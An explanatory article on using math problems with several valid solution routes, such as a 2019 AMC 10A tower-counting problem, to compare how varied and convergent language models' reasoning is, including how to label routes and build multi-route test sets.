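# Problems with several valid solution routes as a test of how varied AI reasoning is

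## Problems with several correct solution methods and what they can show

Many problems have one correct answer but several correct ways to reach it. A counting problem can sometimes be solved by either a matching argument or casework, and a programmer can sort a list with many different algorithms. When researchers give such problems to several AI models, they can compare the methods as well as the answers, and see whether the models use a range of methods or all choose the same one. This matters when people treat one model's agreement with another as a second opinion, because models that reason the same way may also make the same mistakes.

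The models are large language models, programs trained to continue text. Many write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) distinguishes several activities within a trace on a mathematics problem, including planning, execution, open exploration and checking. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) split 1,260 traces from five models into about 247,700 steps, just under 200 per trace, and found frequent backtracking and self-correction. It also found that the causal dependencies between steps inside a model do not match the structure of the written argument. A trace may not show everything the model computed, so statements about a model's method describe only the argument it wrote down.

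A route, also called a strategy, approach or solution family in papers, is a way of solving a problem, identified by the step that determines the argument's form. A multi-route item is a test problem with at least two known, correct and distinct routes. An evaluator is a model that must solve or assess an item independently of the other models.

### One problem, two routes

The AMC 10 is a contest for American high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) owns its problems. Problem 17 of the 2019 AMC 10A asks how many different towers, each 8 cubes high, a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes. One cube stays unused, and cubes of the same colour are interchangeable. A forum copy titled *AMC 10A 2019 Problem 17* lists the answer options as 24, 288, 312, 1260 and 40,320.

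The matching route puts the unused cube back. Take any tower of 8 and place the leftover cube on top: the result is an arrangement of all 9 cubes. Removing the top cube recovers the original tower, so no two towers lead to the same arrangement, and every arrangement of 9 comes from some tower. There are therefore exactly as many towers of 8 as arrangements of 9. Nine distinct cubes would have 9! = 362,880 orders, but swapping cubes of one colour changes nothing, so the count is

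$$\frac{9!}{2!\,3!\,4!}=\frac{362{,}880}{288}=1260.$$

The casework route asks which colour the leftover cube has, and counts the towers of 8 in each case:

- Red left out (1 red, 3 blue, 4 green): 8!/(3!4!) = 280.
- Blue left out (2 red, 2 blue, 4 green): 8!/(2!2!4!) = 420.
- Green left out (2 red, 3 blue, 3 green): 8!/(2!3!3!) = 560.

The total is again 1260. Art of Problem Solving's *2019 AMC 10A Problems/Problem 17*, a page on a site where contest enthusiasts collect solutions, gives both arguments under the titles "Clever Bijection" and "Casework". Random Math's *Problem 17* also has both, and notes that together they yield an extension of Pascal's identity. With *a*, *b* and *c* cubes of the three colours and *n* = *a* + *b* + *c*, that extension is

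$$\frac{n!}{a!\,b!\,c!}=\frac{(n-1)!}{(a-1)!\,b!\,c!}+\frac{(n-1)!}{a!\,(b-1)!\,c!}+\frac{(n-1)!}{a!\,b!\,(c-1)!}.$$

The matching route computes the left side and the casework route computes the right. The two sides are always equal, so an examiner could not tell the routes apart by their answers, even by changing the numbers of cubes.

Models have produced both arguments. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints a solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro that pairs each tower with an arrangement of all 9 cubes, and one by GPT-5.4 that looks like neither human solution. GPT-5.4 started from all 3⁸ = 6561 ways of colouring 8 positions, subtracted the colourings with too many cubes of some colour, and added back those it had subtracted twice: 6561 − 3489 − 1697 − 577 + 406 + 56 = 1260. The coders classed this as casework because their notes on the problem treat counting by exclusion as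 another form of the same split into cases. A reasonable reader might have called it a third route, depending on the criterion for treating two solutions as the same.

### What a shared answer leaves open

If two evaluators both choose 1260, their agreement is compatible with any pairing of routes. The usual measures of agreement have the same blind spot. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) defines answer consensus over repeated samples as

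$$C_A = 1-\frac{H(p)}{\log(\max(2,|\mathcal{A}|))},$$

where *p* is the share of samples that gives each answer, *H* is the entropy of those shares (zero when every sample gives the same answer), and |𝒜| is the number of distinct answers. Ten traces that all end in 1260 score a perfect 1. They score 1 if all ten use the matching route, and they score 1 if five use matching and five use casework. The paper accordingly makes a separate comparison of the claims inside the traces that support the most common answer. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) has a similar complaint about majority voting, in which a system samples several solutions and keeps the most frequent answer: the vote throws away information about the reasoning.

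*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) provides direct evidence that traces can reach the same answer through different steps. It compared traces in 21 pairs of languages and found that overall similarity could stay high while the individual steps and their order differed. The same was true when both traces were in English. But one method can allow its steps in more than one order (someone doing the casework above can take green first), so this result does not establish that the models used different methods.

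Comparing models' internal activations instead of their answers also leaves the question open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) did this for 16 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems. Its main score, centered kernel alignment, is close to 1 when two models represent a set of inputs in the same pattern. The models' representations were similar in the layers before a model's decision becomes detectable, with an average score of 0.875 across pairs, but diverged in the layers after, where the average was 0.274. Some of the similarity may not come from training, since randomly initialised models scored higher against each other than trained ones did.

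One of Usama and Chang's results is relevant to choosing test problems. On science questions and questions about common misconceptions, the models' activations were more alike on problems that most of them failed. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the pattern reversed: similarity was 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed have to compute in similar ways. They call this explanation post hoc and say it needs independent validation.

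If a problem has only one feasible route, every model that solves it takes that route. The same-route probability, meaning the chance that one trace from each of two models follows the same route, is then 1 whether the models are near-copies or have nothing in common, so the problem cannot help distinguish the two cases. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this a design requirement and judges variety of approach only on problems that admit several approaches. Those approaches must be feasible for the models under test. If none of the models can carry through the alternatives, the problem behaves as a single-route problem even when textbooks list several routes.

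### Variety, agreement and coverage

Researchers who use multi-route items ask three different questions, and the answers can come apart:

- How varied are one model's own traces?
- Do different models take the same route?
- How much of the reference set, the list of routes documented for an item (usually from human solutions), do the models cover?

Imagine ten traces on the tower problem from each of two models, all of them correct.

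| Model A | Model B | Routes used by each model | Same-route probability | Reference routes covered by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 matching | 10 matching | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 10 matching | 10 casework | 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| 5 matching, 5 casework | 5 matching, 5 casework | 2 | 0.5 | 2 of 2 |

In the middle row, each model always uses a single method, but the two models never use the same one, and together they cover every method. A study that reported only the variety within each model would not distinguish this row from the top one.

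The *Phrasing* study by Lee and colleagues measures variety within one model by the expected number of distinct approaches among *N* correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, sixteen correct solutions to a problem contained 1.96 approaches on average, although every problem in the set had at least three that worked.

Agreement between models is harder to judge from existing work, because much of it compares features of traces other than the route. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) calls it an open question whether different reasoning models reason differently, and reports a method that identifies, with 80 to 100% accuracy across 12 open models, which of two models wrote a trace. In *ReasoningFlow*, however, Lee and colleagues found that the traces of different models were structurally similar. Neither result gives the probability that two models take the same route, and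 the two findings need not conflict. A model might be identifiable by its habit of rechecking sums even if it follows the same route as the others, and two traces with the same pattern of planning and checking might contain different arguments.

Yang and colleagues give the clearest figures on coverage. They collected 217 human strategies for 80 competition problems from Art of Problem Solving. Four frontier models each recovered between 46% and 69% of these strategies, and together they recovered 81%. The models also found 50 valid strategies that were not on the human list, since a reference set includes only what people happened to write up.

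### Default route and repertoire

A person who knows both solutions to the tower problem may still start with casework every time, and so may a model that can produce both. A model's default route is the one it takes most often when the prompt asks only for a solution, and its repertoire is the set of routes it can produce when the prompt asks for several.

Yang and colleagues used both kinds of prompt. With the plain request, the four models solved 95 to 100% of the problems. The coverage figures come from the prompt that demanded multiple distinct strategies, so they describe which strategies a model can produce when asked for several. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 46% of the human strategies, but this doesn't show which one it would use by default, and two models that can produce the same strategies could have different defaults. The two tower solutions also come from the multiple-strategy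 prompt, since both records include a name for the strategy, which only that prompt requested. GPT-5.4 may have offered its subtraction argument after one or two more ordinary solutions, so the record is not evidence that GPT-5.4 prefers it.

Identifying a model's default method requires sampling the model repeatedly on the same problem. If a model uses the matching route in six traces out of ten, matching is its default, but a single query will show a different route four times in ten. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues asked each model once per problem and prompt, which works better for listing strategies than for identifying defaults. Asking for several solutions can also lower a model's accuracy. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76 of the 80 problems when it had to give one solution and 69 when it had to give several.

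Whether to measure a model's range of methods or its default method depends on the use. A tutoring system that has to follow a pupil's own method needs a wide range. Someone who polls five models to check an answer mostly gets their default methods, since an ordinary question asks for one solution, and models that share a default can also share an error.

### Multiple-solution tasks in mathematics education

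Teachers and education researchers were setting such problems well before anyone gave them to language models. Leikin (2009), in *Exploring Mathematical Creativity Using Multiple Solution Tasks*, proposed using them to evaluate mathematical creativity. Leikin (2017) defines a multiple-solution task as one that explicitly requires learners to solve a problem using multiple strategies. In one of her examples, a jam maker divides 80 litres equally among some jars, then empties 4 of the jars into the rest and finds that each remaining jar has gained a quarter of what it held. A pupil can find the original number of jars by setting up an equation, or by noticing that 4 jarfuls, handed out a quarter of a jarful at a time, are enough for 16 jars, which makes 20 with the 4 that were emptied.

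Problems with several solution methods differ from problems with several correct answers. *Creativity in Mathematics and Task Types*, from the University of Haifa's Range Center, calls the first kind multiple-strategy tasks and the second multiple-outcome tasks.

Leikin also defined terms that apply to models almost unchanged. Her expert solution space is the most complete collection of solutions known at a given moment, and corresponds to the reference set. An individual solution space contains the solutions one person can produce, on the spot or after several attempts, and corresponds to a repertoire. A collective solution space contains the solutions a group produces, and is usually broader than any member's own. One trainee teacher on her course saw that different people have different solutions, but asked, "how can I do it alone?" Another recalled that the group always had at least three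 or four solutions.

Yang and colleagues drew on this framework to define a distinct strategy, and their multiple-strategy prompt resembles one of Leikin's tasks in form. Because the prompt requires several solutions, it measures the range of strategies a model can produce. Testing whether models converge by default requires asking for only one solution and comparing the responses.

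## When two solutions count as the same route

Any figure for how many routes models use, or how often two models share one, depends on which solutions count as the same route. For example, the coders filed GPT-5.4's subtraction argument under casework. Researchers have used different rules for these decisions.

Yang and colleagues group solutions by their "decisive reasoning move", the step that gives the argument its form. It can be an insight at the start or a late step that completes the logic. Solutions that differ only in algebraic manipulation, order of computation or style of explanation count as the same route. The coders draw up a separate list of routes for each problem, with notes on the variants that belong under each label.

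In the *Phrasing* study, Lee and colleagues call two solutions different if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects: the mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), the structural set-up (such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly), or the representational viewpoint (such as coordinate geometry or synthetic geometry, which reasons from the figure without coordinates). As written, this rule is finer than Yang and colleagues', under which a new tool matters only if it changes the form of the argument.

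In practice Lee and colleagues used the definition with two opposite tie-breakers. To select problems, they had a language model compare solution plans, and told it that different viewpoints count as different approaches even when both plans compute the same quantity. To cluster the solutions that models then wrote, they told the judge to merge whenever a distinction was ambiguous, and to ignore "equivalent reformulations of the same core idea". They had a good reason: in early trials the judge kept separating solutions over notation or an extra verification step. But a problem can now qualify as having three approaches under a splitting rule, while a merging rule counts the approaches that models take. Some of the gap between the three or more available approaches and the 1.96 found for Qwen2.5-7B may come from the change of rule. (The plan judge had one instruction that pulled the other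 way, which was to count all plans as one approach if the problem has a single standard method.)

*Rewarding the Rare* (2026), a paper on training models to solve problems creatively, has the coarsest criterion. Its judge separates solutions only if their overarching strategies are completely distinct. The judge must state its criteria before grouping the solutions, but it sees the solutions first, so the criteria can change from one problem to the next.

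### Reformulations of the same cases

In their notes on the tower problem, the coders also placed generating functions under casework, as an algebraic encoding of the same cases. A generating function stores counts as the coefficients of a polynomial or series. Here each colour gets one factor, with a term for every number of cubes of that colour a tower might use:

$$\left(1+x+\frac{x^2}{2!}\right)\left(1+x+\frac{x^2}{2!}+\frac{x^3}{3!}\right)\left(1+x+\frac{x^2}{2!}+\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^4}{4!}\right).$$

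The number of towers is 8! times the coefficient of *x*⁸. The highest power in the product is *x*⁹, so an *x*⁸ term arises only by taking the second-highest power from one factor and the highest from the others. There are three ways to do that, and after multiplying by 8! they contribute 280, 420 and 560. These are the same as the casework totals, so the notes are right about generating functions.

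They are less convincing for GPT-5.4's solution, which sorts colourings by the limits they break and never produces 280, 420 or 560. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, it would probably count as a different approach because it starts from all 6561 colourings and uses a different tool, inclusion–exclusion. The generating function solution would probably count as different too, unless the judge considered it an equivalent reformulation.

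The generating function also connects casework to inclusion–exclusion. Each factor above is the series for *eˣ* with its tail cut off. Writing each factor as *eˣ* minus the missing tail and multiplying out gives GPT-5.4's numbers. The *e*³ˣ term contributes 3⁸ = 6561, the red tail times *e*²ˣ contributes the 3489 colourings with too much red, and so on. The generating function is therefore a reformulation of both arguments. If every reformulation counts as the same route, casework and inclusion–exclusion are one route, so anyone who merges reformulations has to decide how far to merge them.

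Yang and colleagues used different standards on different problems to decide when two solutions count as the same route. One problem asks for the probability that a walker who starts at 0 and moves one step left or right on each of eight coin tosses ever reaches 4. Two human solutions split the sequences into cases, one by the number of heads and the other by the toss on which the walker first reaches 4. These have separate labels, which seems reasonable. A third label covers solutions that use Pascal's triangle, but the solution listed under it also splits by first arrival and finds the same 1, 4 and 14 paths. A new notation for the same cases therefore counted as a separate route here, although it did not on the tower problem.

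A number theory problem has a similar pair. It asks for the smallest *m* such that *m*⁴ + 1 is divisible by 289, which is 17². Both human solutions take a root *a* modulo 17, write *m* = *a* + 17*k* and solve for *k*. One of them expands the fourth power:

$$(a+17k)^4+1\equiv a^4+1+4a^3\cdot 17k \pmod{289}.$$

The remaining terms vanish because they contain 17². The other solution cites Hensel's lemma, a theorem about lifting roots from a prime to its powers, and reaches the same equation, since 4*a*³ is the derivative of *a*⁴ + 1. The coders gave the two solutions different labels, but their notes for the Hensel label include direct lifting, which describes the binomial solution quite well.

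### Coordinates and mixed solutions

Suppose one solver cuts a figure into triangles and uses similarity to find their areas, while another places the figure in coordinates, finds the same corners and adds the same areas. Lee and colleagues use coordinate and synthetic geometry as their example of two viewpoints, so these are different approaches under the definition. But a judge following their clustering instructions would probably put them in the same cluster.

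Yang and colleagues coded a similar case. The problem is to find the area where two triangles drawn inside a regular hexagon overlap. GPT-5.4 took the smaller triangle, used coordinates to locate its corner pieces, and subtracted three congruent pieces to get 15√3/32. The coders grouped this with the human solutions that cut up the figure and find lengths by similarity or trigonometry. That is a sensible reading of their definition, because the decisive step was cutting up the figure and the coordinates were only used to find lengths. Their label for another GPT-5.4 solution to the same problem is harder to defend. That solution divides the overlap into a central triangle and three side triangles. The coders labelled it a geometric transformation, although it transforms nothing and their entry for the cutting route lists a dissection of the same form.

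Some solutions have several stages, and a solver could do each stage in more than one way. In the number theory problem, a solver must find the prime 17, then the roots modulo 17, then the lifted roots. Yang and colleagues label such a solution by its dominant step, which here is the lifting. DeepSeek and Claude found the roots modulo 17 in different ways, but their solutions received the same label. GPT-5.4 wrote the unknown as a power of 3 modulo 289 and solved for the exponent, so its solution received a different label.

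A reasoning trace can also change route halfway. For example, a solver might begin the tower problem by cases, get 280 for the case where a red cube is left over, then notice that the unused cube can go on top and finish with 9!/(2!3!4!). The final argument doesn't use the 280, so the decisive step is matching each tower with an arrangement of all nine cubes. But a study of what the model *tried* would count two routes. Labeling is harder if the solver completes both arguments and uses one to check the other, because neither is clearly dominant. Yang and colleagues let their AI coders answer "uncertain" when a solution overlapped several routes, while Lee and colleagues required exactly one group per solution. A study that asks whether two models rest their answers on the same reasoning should label each solution by the argument that produced the answer, and record abandoned and checking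 routes separately.

### A yes or no, or a distance

Logicians have looked for an exact criterion for when two proofs are the same. *A New Conjecture About Identity of Proofs* (2021) sorts the existing proposals into two families. The first, normalisation, removes detours from a formal proof, such as a lemma proved only to be applied immediately. Two proofs are the same if they reduce to the same normal form. The second, generality, keeps only a diagram of which parts of a proof have to match one another. Two proofs are the same if they have the same diagram.

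Both criteria give a yes-or-no answer, but they apply to derivations written in a formal system. *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality* says that deciding between two proofs of Pythagoras's theorem this way could seem "pretty hopeless". Normalisation is also a problem for contest solutions because the lemma it removes may be the idea that a reader would call the route. According to *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs*, there is still no satisfactory notion of two proofs using the same argument, and the question is closely related to that of when two programs present the same algorithm.

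Informal judgements of whether two solutions are the same depend on how closely the judge looks. *Only one proof*, a message on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, discusses two proofs of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. Both proofs find a set of local patterns, at least one of which must appear in every map and none of which can appear in a smallest counterexample. Asked whether the proofs are essentially the same, the writer answers "Yes and no". The writer also suggests that differences between arguments look smaller to a more powerful intellect, which makes "the same in essence" a poor basis for classification.

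One alternative is to measure how far apart two solutions are. David Hilbert had a related idea in a note for a 24th problem, which he left out of his 1900 Paris lecture. *Proof identity for mere mortals* (2014) quotes him as writing that, given two routes, "it is necessary to investigate the area lying between the two routes". The generating function in the tower problem is a small part of such an area.

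Reasoning path divergence, one of the metrics that Lee and colleagues examined, gives a number instead of a verdict. A language model breaks solution *A* into *m* steps and solution *B* into *n* steps, and an embedding model turns each step into a vector. The distance is then

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{1\le j\le n}\bigl(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\bigr),$$

the average distance from each step of *A* to the nearest step of *B*. If *B* contains everything in *A* and a second argument as well, *d*(*A*, *B*) is zero while *d*(*B*, *A*) may be large. For a solution that completes two routes, this is informative, since a single label would hide one of them. Order has no effect on the score, so doing the three colour cases in another sequence costs nothing.

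A distance between solutions has to measure how their methods differ, and conventional text metrics can fail to do this. Lee and colleagues show two solutions that use the same discriminant argument but score as further apart on these metrics than two solutions with different mechanisms and similar notation. Counting routes, or computing a same-route probability, also requires choosing a distance threshold, which can group solutions inconsistently: *A* can be close to *B*, and *B* to *C*, while *A* and *C* are too far apart. Routes need a yes-or-no rule that avoids this. Distances are more useful alongside the resulting labels, to show which different routes are similar.

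### Labels for one problem or for many

Yang and colleagues group solutions separately for each problem, without assuming that "casework" or "coordinate geometry" means the same thing on every problem. In the coin-toss problem, one shared label for casework would merge the split by number of heads with the split by first arrival, and two models that divided the problem in unrelated ways would appear to agree. Lee and colleagues' groups are also specific to each problem. Their definition is the same everywhere, but the judge forms and names new groups for each problem.

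Local labels are enough for the same-route probability, which compares two models on one item before any averaging. They don't support a statement such as "this model prefers casework in combinatorics", which needs a label that means the same thing across problems. Their level of detail can also vary from problem to problem. If coders merge inclusion–exclusion into casework on one problem and separate Hensel's lemma from a binomial expansion on another, models will look more alike on the first problem even if their habits are the same on both. An average over the two then mixes different measurements. Coders can avoid part of this by using local labels to decide whether two solutions match, and adding a broad shared tag, such as "casework", only to describe tendencies across problems.

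### Ten traces, one route or four

Take ten invented traces on the tower problem, five from each of two models, all correct.

| Method in the trace | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases by the colour of the unused cube | 3 | 1 |
| Inclusion–exclusion | 1 | 2 |
| Generating function | 1 | 1 |
| Cases by the colour of the top cube, repeated down the tower | 0 | 1 |

The same ten traces give different same-route probabilities depending on how routes are labelled. With a coarse label, "splits the count into parts and combines them", all ten follow one route, and the probability is 1. If each row is a route, there are four routes and the probability is (3×1 + 1×2 + 1×1 + 0×1)/25 = 0.24. Merging only the generating function with the first row, because it has the same three cases, gives 0.4.

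Merging can never lower this figure. If models *A* and *B* take route *i* with probabilities *pᵢ* and *qᵢ*, and coders merge routes 1 and 2, then

$$(p_1+p_2)(q_1+q_2)=p_1q_1+p_2q_2+(p_1q_2+p_2q_1),$$

and the bracket at the end, which is the amount added, is never negative. So coarse labels favour a finding of convergence.

The choice between coarse and fine labels can change which pair of models appears more similar. Suppose both models in one pair always split by cases, but one uses the unused colour and the other uses inclusion–exclusion. In a second pair, each model uses the unused colour half the time and matching the other half. With coarse labels, the probability that both models take the same route is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. With fine labels, the probabilities are 0 and 0.5.

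Counts in real experiments also depend on the judge. Lee and colleagues counted the approaches Qwen2.5-3B used before and after several kinds of training, first with GPT-5.2 as judge and then with Claude Sonnet 5. Both judges found more approaches in the original model than in any of the four trained versions. But the version trained to vary its equations had the highest count of the four under GPT-5.2, at 1.88, and the lowest under Claude, at 1.71. Differences of this size are within the variation between training runs, so they are too small to rank the four methods. They do show that, even with a written definition, the judge partly decides which solutions count as the same route.

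### Fixing the level of detail first

Researchers who claim that models converge on a route therefore have to choose the level of detail at which they compare routes before they see the traces, and state it with the claim. Otherwise they could report the ten traces above as complete convergence or as four routes, whichever suited their argument.

Yang and colleagues first built their lists of routes from human solutions, but in a small number of cases they refined the routes after model outputs revealed new distinctions or equivalences. Decisions made after seeing outputs can bring in new criteria. On a problem about the largest subset of 1 to 25 in which no two elements add up to a third, the two AI coders disagreed over a Gemini solution, with one matching it to a known pigeonhole argument and the other calling it new. The human adjudicators called it new, explaining that it was similar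 to the known argument but showed more mathematical creativity, which isn't part of the decisive-move definition.

Nobody can list every route in advance, as the 50 valid strategies missing from the human list show. But researchers can decide in advance whether new notation for the same cases makes a new route, whether coordinates matter, which stage of a long solution determines its label, and how to label a trace that completes two arguments. They can then give an unexpected solution a new label under the same rules. Lee and colleagues came close to fixing the rules in advance by developing their clustering instructions on a separate set of solutions, although the judge still drew the boundaries while looking at each problem's solutions. Coders can also record a broad family and a variant within it for every trace, so that anyone who doubts the chosen level can recompute the result at the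 other one.

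## Building a test set from problems with documented alternative solutions

A multi-route test set needs problems whose solution routes someone has already worked out. Researchers can collect routes from published human solutions, as Yang and colleagues did, or have a model propose routes and then check that they work, as Lee and colleagues did.

### Starting from human solutions

Yang and colleagues chose 80 problems from the 2016 to 2025 editions of the AMC 10, the AMC 12 (its counterpart for older students) and the AIME, a harder contest for students who do well on those two. The set has 14 problems in algebra, 19 in combinatorics, 16 in geometry, 15 in number theory and 16 in probability. They left out geometry problems whose statements depend on a diagram, because a model that misreads a picture may fail for reasons unrelated to its choice of method. They kept problems that describe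 a figure in words.

Yang and colleagues also balanced the set by the number of solutions on Art of Problem Solving. Choosing only the problems with the longest solution pages would have biased the set towards problems with unusually many known routes. In the final inventory, 43 problems have three to six human routes and 13 have only one. They included these 13 to see whether models could find alternatives where few human solutions are recorded, and the models did so for eight. The other five still have only one known route, so a study of agreement between models should leave them out.

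The next step was to group the human solutions into routes. One pair of coders independently worked through 14 problems and another pair through 16. Coders often gave the same route different names, so the team first matched up their labels in temporary slots for each problem, then checked whether both coders had marked each slot as present or absent. They agreed on 168 of 180 slots, or 93.3%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

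$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa was 0.865, which implies a chance agreement of about 51%.

These figures probably overstate how well the coders agreed about routes. Matching the labels already settles some hard questions about whether two descriptions refer to the same route. The 180 slots also come to six per problem, while the average problem has 2.71 routes, so many of the agreements are probably on slots that both coders left empty. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests agreement would be a little under 90% without those slots. The coders resolved their disagreements by discussion and applied the resulting scheme to the other 50 problems, for which the paper gives no agreement figure.

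The list also includes valid new routes from the models. The coin-toss problem, for example, had four human routes, and the models added three. One of these, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the reflection principle. Mirroring the part of a path after its first arrival at 4 gives a one-to-one pairing between the eight-step paths that reach 4 but end below it and those that end above it. The number of successful paths is therefore twice the number that end above 4, plus the number that end exactly there, or 2(1 + 8) + 28 = 46 out of 256. None of the four human routes pairs up paths in this way.

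### Starting from routes proposed by a model

Lee and colleagues began with the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a widely used collection of high-school competition problems, and filtered them in four steps:

1. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Lee and colleagues dropped problems that it solved less than 20% of the time, and problems whose solutions averaged under 300 tokens (words or pieces of words).
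2. GPT-5.2 proposed four different approaches to each remaining problem. Each was a plan of three to eight steps that did not give the answer.
3. Qwen3-4B tried each plan eight times. A plan survived if at least one attempt reached the correct answer.
4. GPT-5.2 judged which surviving plans were really different. A problem stayed in the set if it had at least three.

About a third of the problems (2,469) passed. Lee and colleagues set aside 2,000 for training experiments and kept 469 for evaluation. The GPT-5.2 calls cost about $110 in total, whereas Yang and colleagues say the expert effort needed to build route lists limited the size of their set.

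Lee and colleagues tested the judge on 50 problems with human labels. About 96% of the problems it accepted should have passed, and it accepted 87% of all the problems that should have. If the same error rate holds for the evaluation set, around 17 of the 469 problems don't have three approaches. In a separate comparison, the share of accepted problems that should have passed fell from 98% to 87% when Claude Sonnet 5 both proposed and judged the plans, so the choice of model affects the quality of the set.

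The third step is lenient. If a plan leads to the right answer with probability *q* on each attempt, it survives with probability

$$1-(1-q)^8.$$

A plan that works one time in ten therefore passes 57% of the time. A problem can enter the set with one easy approach and two that Qwen3-4B rarely completes. If models all choose the easy approach, the result may reflect how hard the alternatives are.

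The step also checks only the final answer, which can be right even when the solution contains an error. Lee and colleagues print six solutions to a problem that asks for the length of the angle bisector from *C* in a triangle with *AB* = 9, *BC* = 12 and *AC* = 15. All six reach 4√10, but two of them state that the right angle is at *A* instead of *B*, which is opposite the longest side. Neither solution uses this claim, so the mistake doesn't affect the answer. It could matter on a similar problem, so someone who wants a reference solution for each route should read the argument as well as the answer.

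### What each method misses

Yang and colleagues' results give some idea of how incomplete each kind of list is. The four models together found 225 routes, including 175 of the 217 human ones and the 50 new ones. The combined list had 267 routes, of which the human solutions covered 81% and the models' solutions covered 84%. A set built only from the models' proposals would have lacked 42 documented human routes.

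Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Treating the two lists of routes as two catches gives

$$\frac{217\times 225}{175}=279$$

routes in total, or 12 that neither list contains. The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, and they probably aren't. If the models learned from some of the same human solutions, they would find documented routes more easily than undocumented ones, so 279 is likely to be too low.

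The human list is least complete for problems where few people have posted solutions. The 13 problems with one human route make up 16% of the set but account for 30% of the new routes (15 of 50). Other valid solutions to these problems often existed, but nobody had posted them.

Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about the same archive. In *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, they say it approximates the complete set of viable human solutions to each problem. The 50 extra routes are evidence against this unless people would not have found them, which seems unlikely for the reflection principle, a standard tool in probability.

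Ye and colleagues also note that later contributors often build on earlier solutions, and that the earliest ones tend to be the most common and intuitive. This makes the archive a poor guide to how often people use each route. People have more reason to post an unusual solution to the tower problem than to repeat a casework solution that is already there. A page with one matching solution and one casework solution therefore doesn't show that half of human solvers use matching. To compare how often models and people use each route, researchers would need a sample of what people wrote when they first solved the problem.

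The number of people who post may also explain why two studies disagree about how difficulty affects the number of solutions. Ye and colleagues found the most solutions for contests of medium difficulty, such as the AMC 10 and AIME, and fewer for olympiads. They suggest that the complexity of olympiad problems limits the number of workable strategies. But when Lee and colleagues ran their filter on other collections, the share of problems with at least three approaches rose with difficulty, from 0.7% for the school-level GSM8K to 33% for MATH and 49% for OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Perhaps olympiad pages list fewer solutions because fewer people can write them. The comparison is loose, since the top olympiads ask for proofs and Lee and colleagues' filter needs a final answer to check. The filter also removes problems with short solutions, which must partly explain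 the low figure for GSM8K.

A model-made set has a different bias. It contains only problems for which GPT-5.2 can propose at least three approaches that Qwen3-4B can complete. The prompt also says to assume that the solver works by hand, which discourages solutions that rely on a computer search. Such a set suits a test of convergence because at least one small model can carry out the alternatives. It is less suitable for measuring coverage. For example, if GPT-5.2 is one of the models being tested, the reference set consists of its own suggestions, so the test can't penalize it for missing a human solution that it never proposes.

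The choice of solver also affects which problems pass the filter. When Lee and colleagues repeated the filtering with GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger solver, 30 problems passed that had failed with Qwen3-4B. A researcher who tests frontier models on a set filtered by a small model will miss problems like these, on which only stronger models have a real choice of routes.

A sensible compromise is to pool both sources. The list would start with human solutions, several models from different developers would propose additions, and people would check and group all the routes by the same rule. Researchers should also record the source of each route so that they can recompute a model's coverage without the routes it proposed.

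### Larger and newer collections

CreativeMath has more problems than either set. Ye and colleagues collected its 6,469 problems and 14,223 solutions from Art of Problem Solving, covering eight competitions and leaving out problems with images. Each problem has 2.2 solutions on average, but nobody has grouped these separate write-ups into routes, and two solutions to the same problem may differ only in their algebra.

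Their own experiments used a smaller sample of 50 problems per competition, 400 in all, with 605 solutions, or only about 1.5 per problem. Sampling every competition equally gives more weight to the easiest and hardest contests, which have fewer solutions. They also required each problem and all its reference solutions to fit into 3,000 tokens, because one of the models could process only about 4,000. This rule tends to exclude problems with many or long solutions, so the full dataset is a better source of problems with several solution routes.

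Official solutions can supplement those people post online. In *MathNet*, Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026) collected 30,676 olympiad problems from the official booklets of 47 countries, published between 1985 and 2025. They used language models to locate and extract each problem and solution, and kept a pair only if it passed a text comparison, a check by GPT-4.1 and human review. Official booklets don't have to include alternative solutions, so MathNet alone is not a ready-made set of problems with several solution routes. But some of its problems also appear on Art of Problem Solving, so researchers can compare the official solutions to those problems with the ones contestants and enthusiasts posted.

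All these collections are public, and Yang and colleagues warn that models may have seen the common solutions in training. Problems published after a model's training avoid this risk. Wen and colleagues list two sources of recent problems: LiveAoPS, a regularly updated snapshot of the Art of Problem Solving forum, and MathArena, which draws on newly released competitions.

However, people have had less time to find alternative solutions to new problems. In Yang and colleagues' set, 6 of the 14 problems from 2024 and 2025 have a single human route, compared with 7 of the 66 older ones. These numbers are small, and the deliberate balance between problems with many routes and problems with few may have contributed to the difference. A researcher who wants unseen problems with several documented routes will often have to collect the routes directly, for instance by asking several mathematicians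 to solve each problem independently.

Commissioning new problems is also possible, but expensive. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) describes a set of 192 research-level problems (70 originals and 122 variants) with solutions by the problem writers. The writers received about $600 for each package of a main problem, related questions and reference solutions, so 70 packages would cost about $42,000. A multi-route version would also need someone to write and check at least one more solution to each problem.

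### What to record for each item

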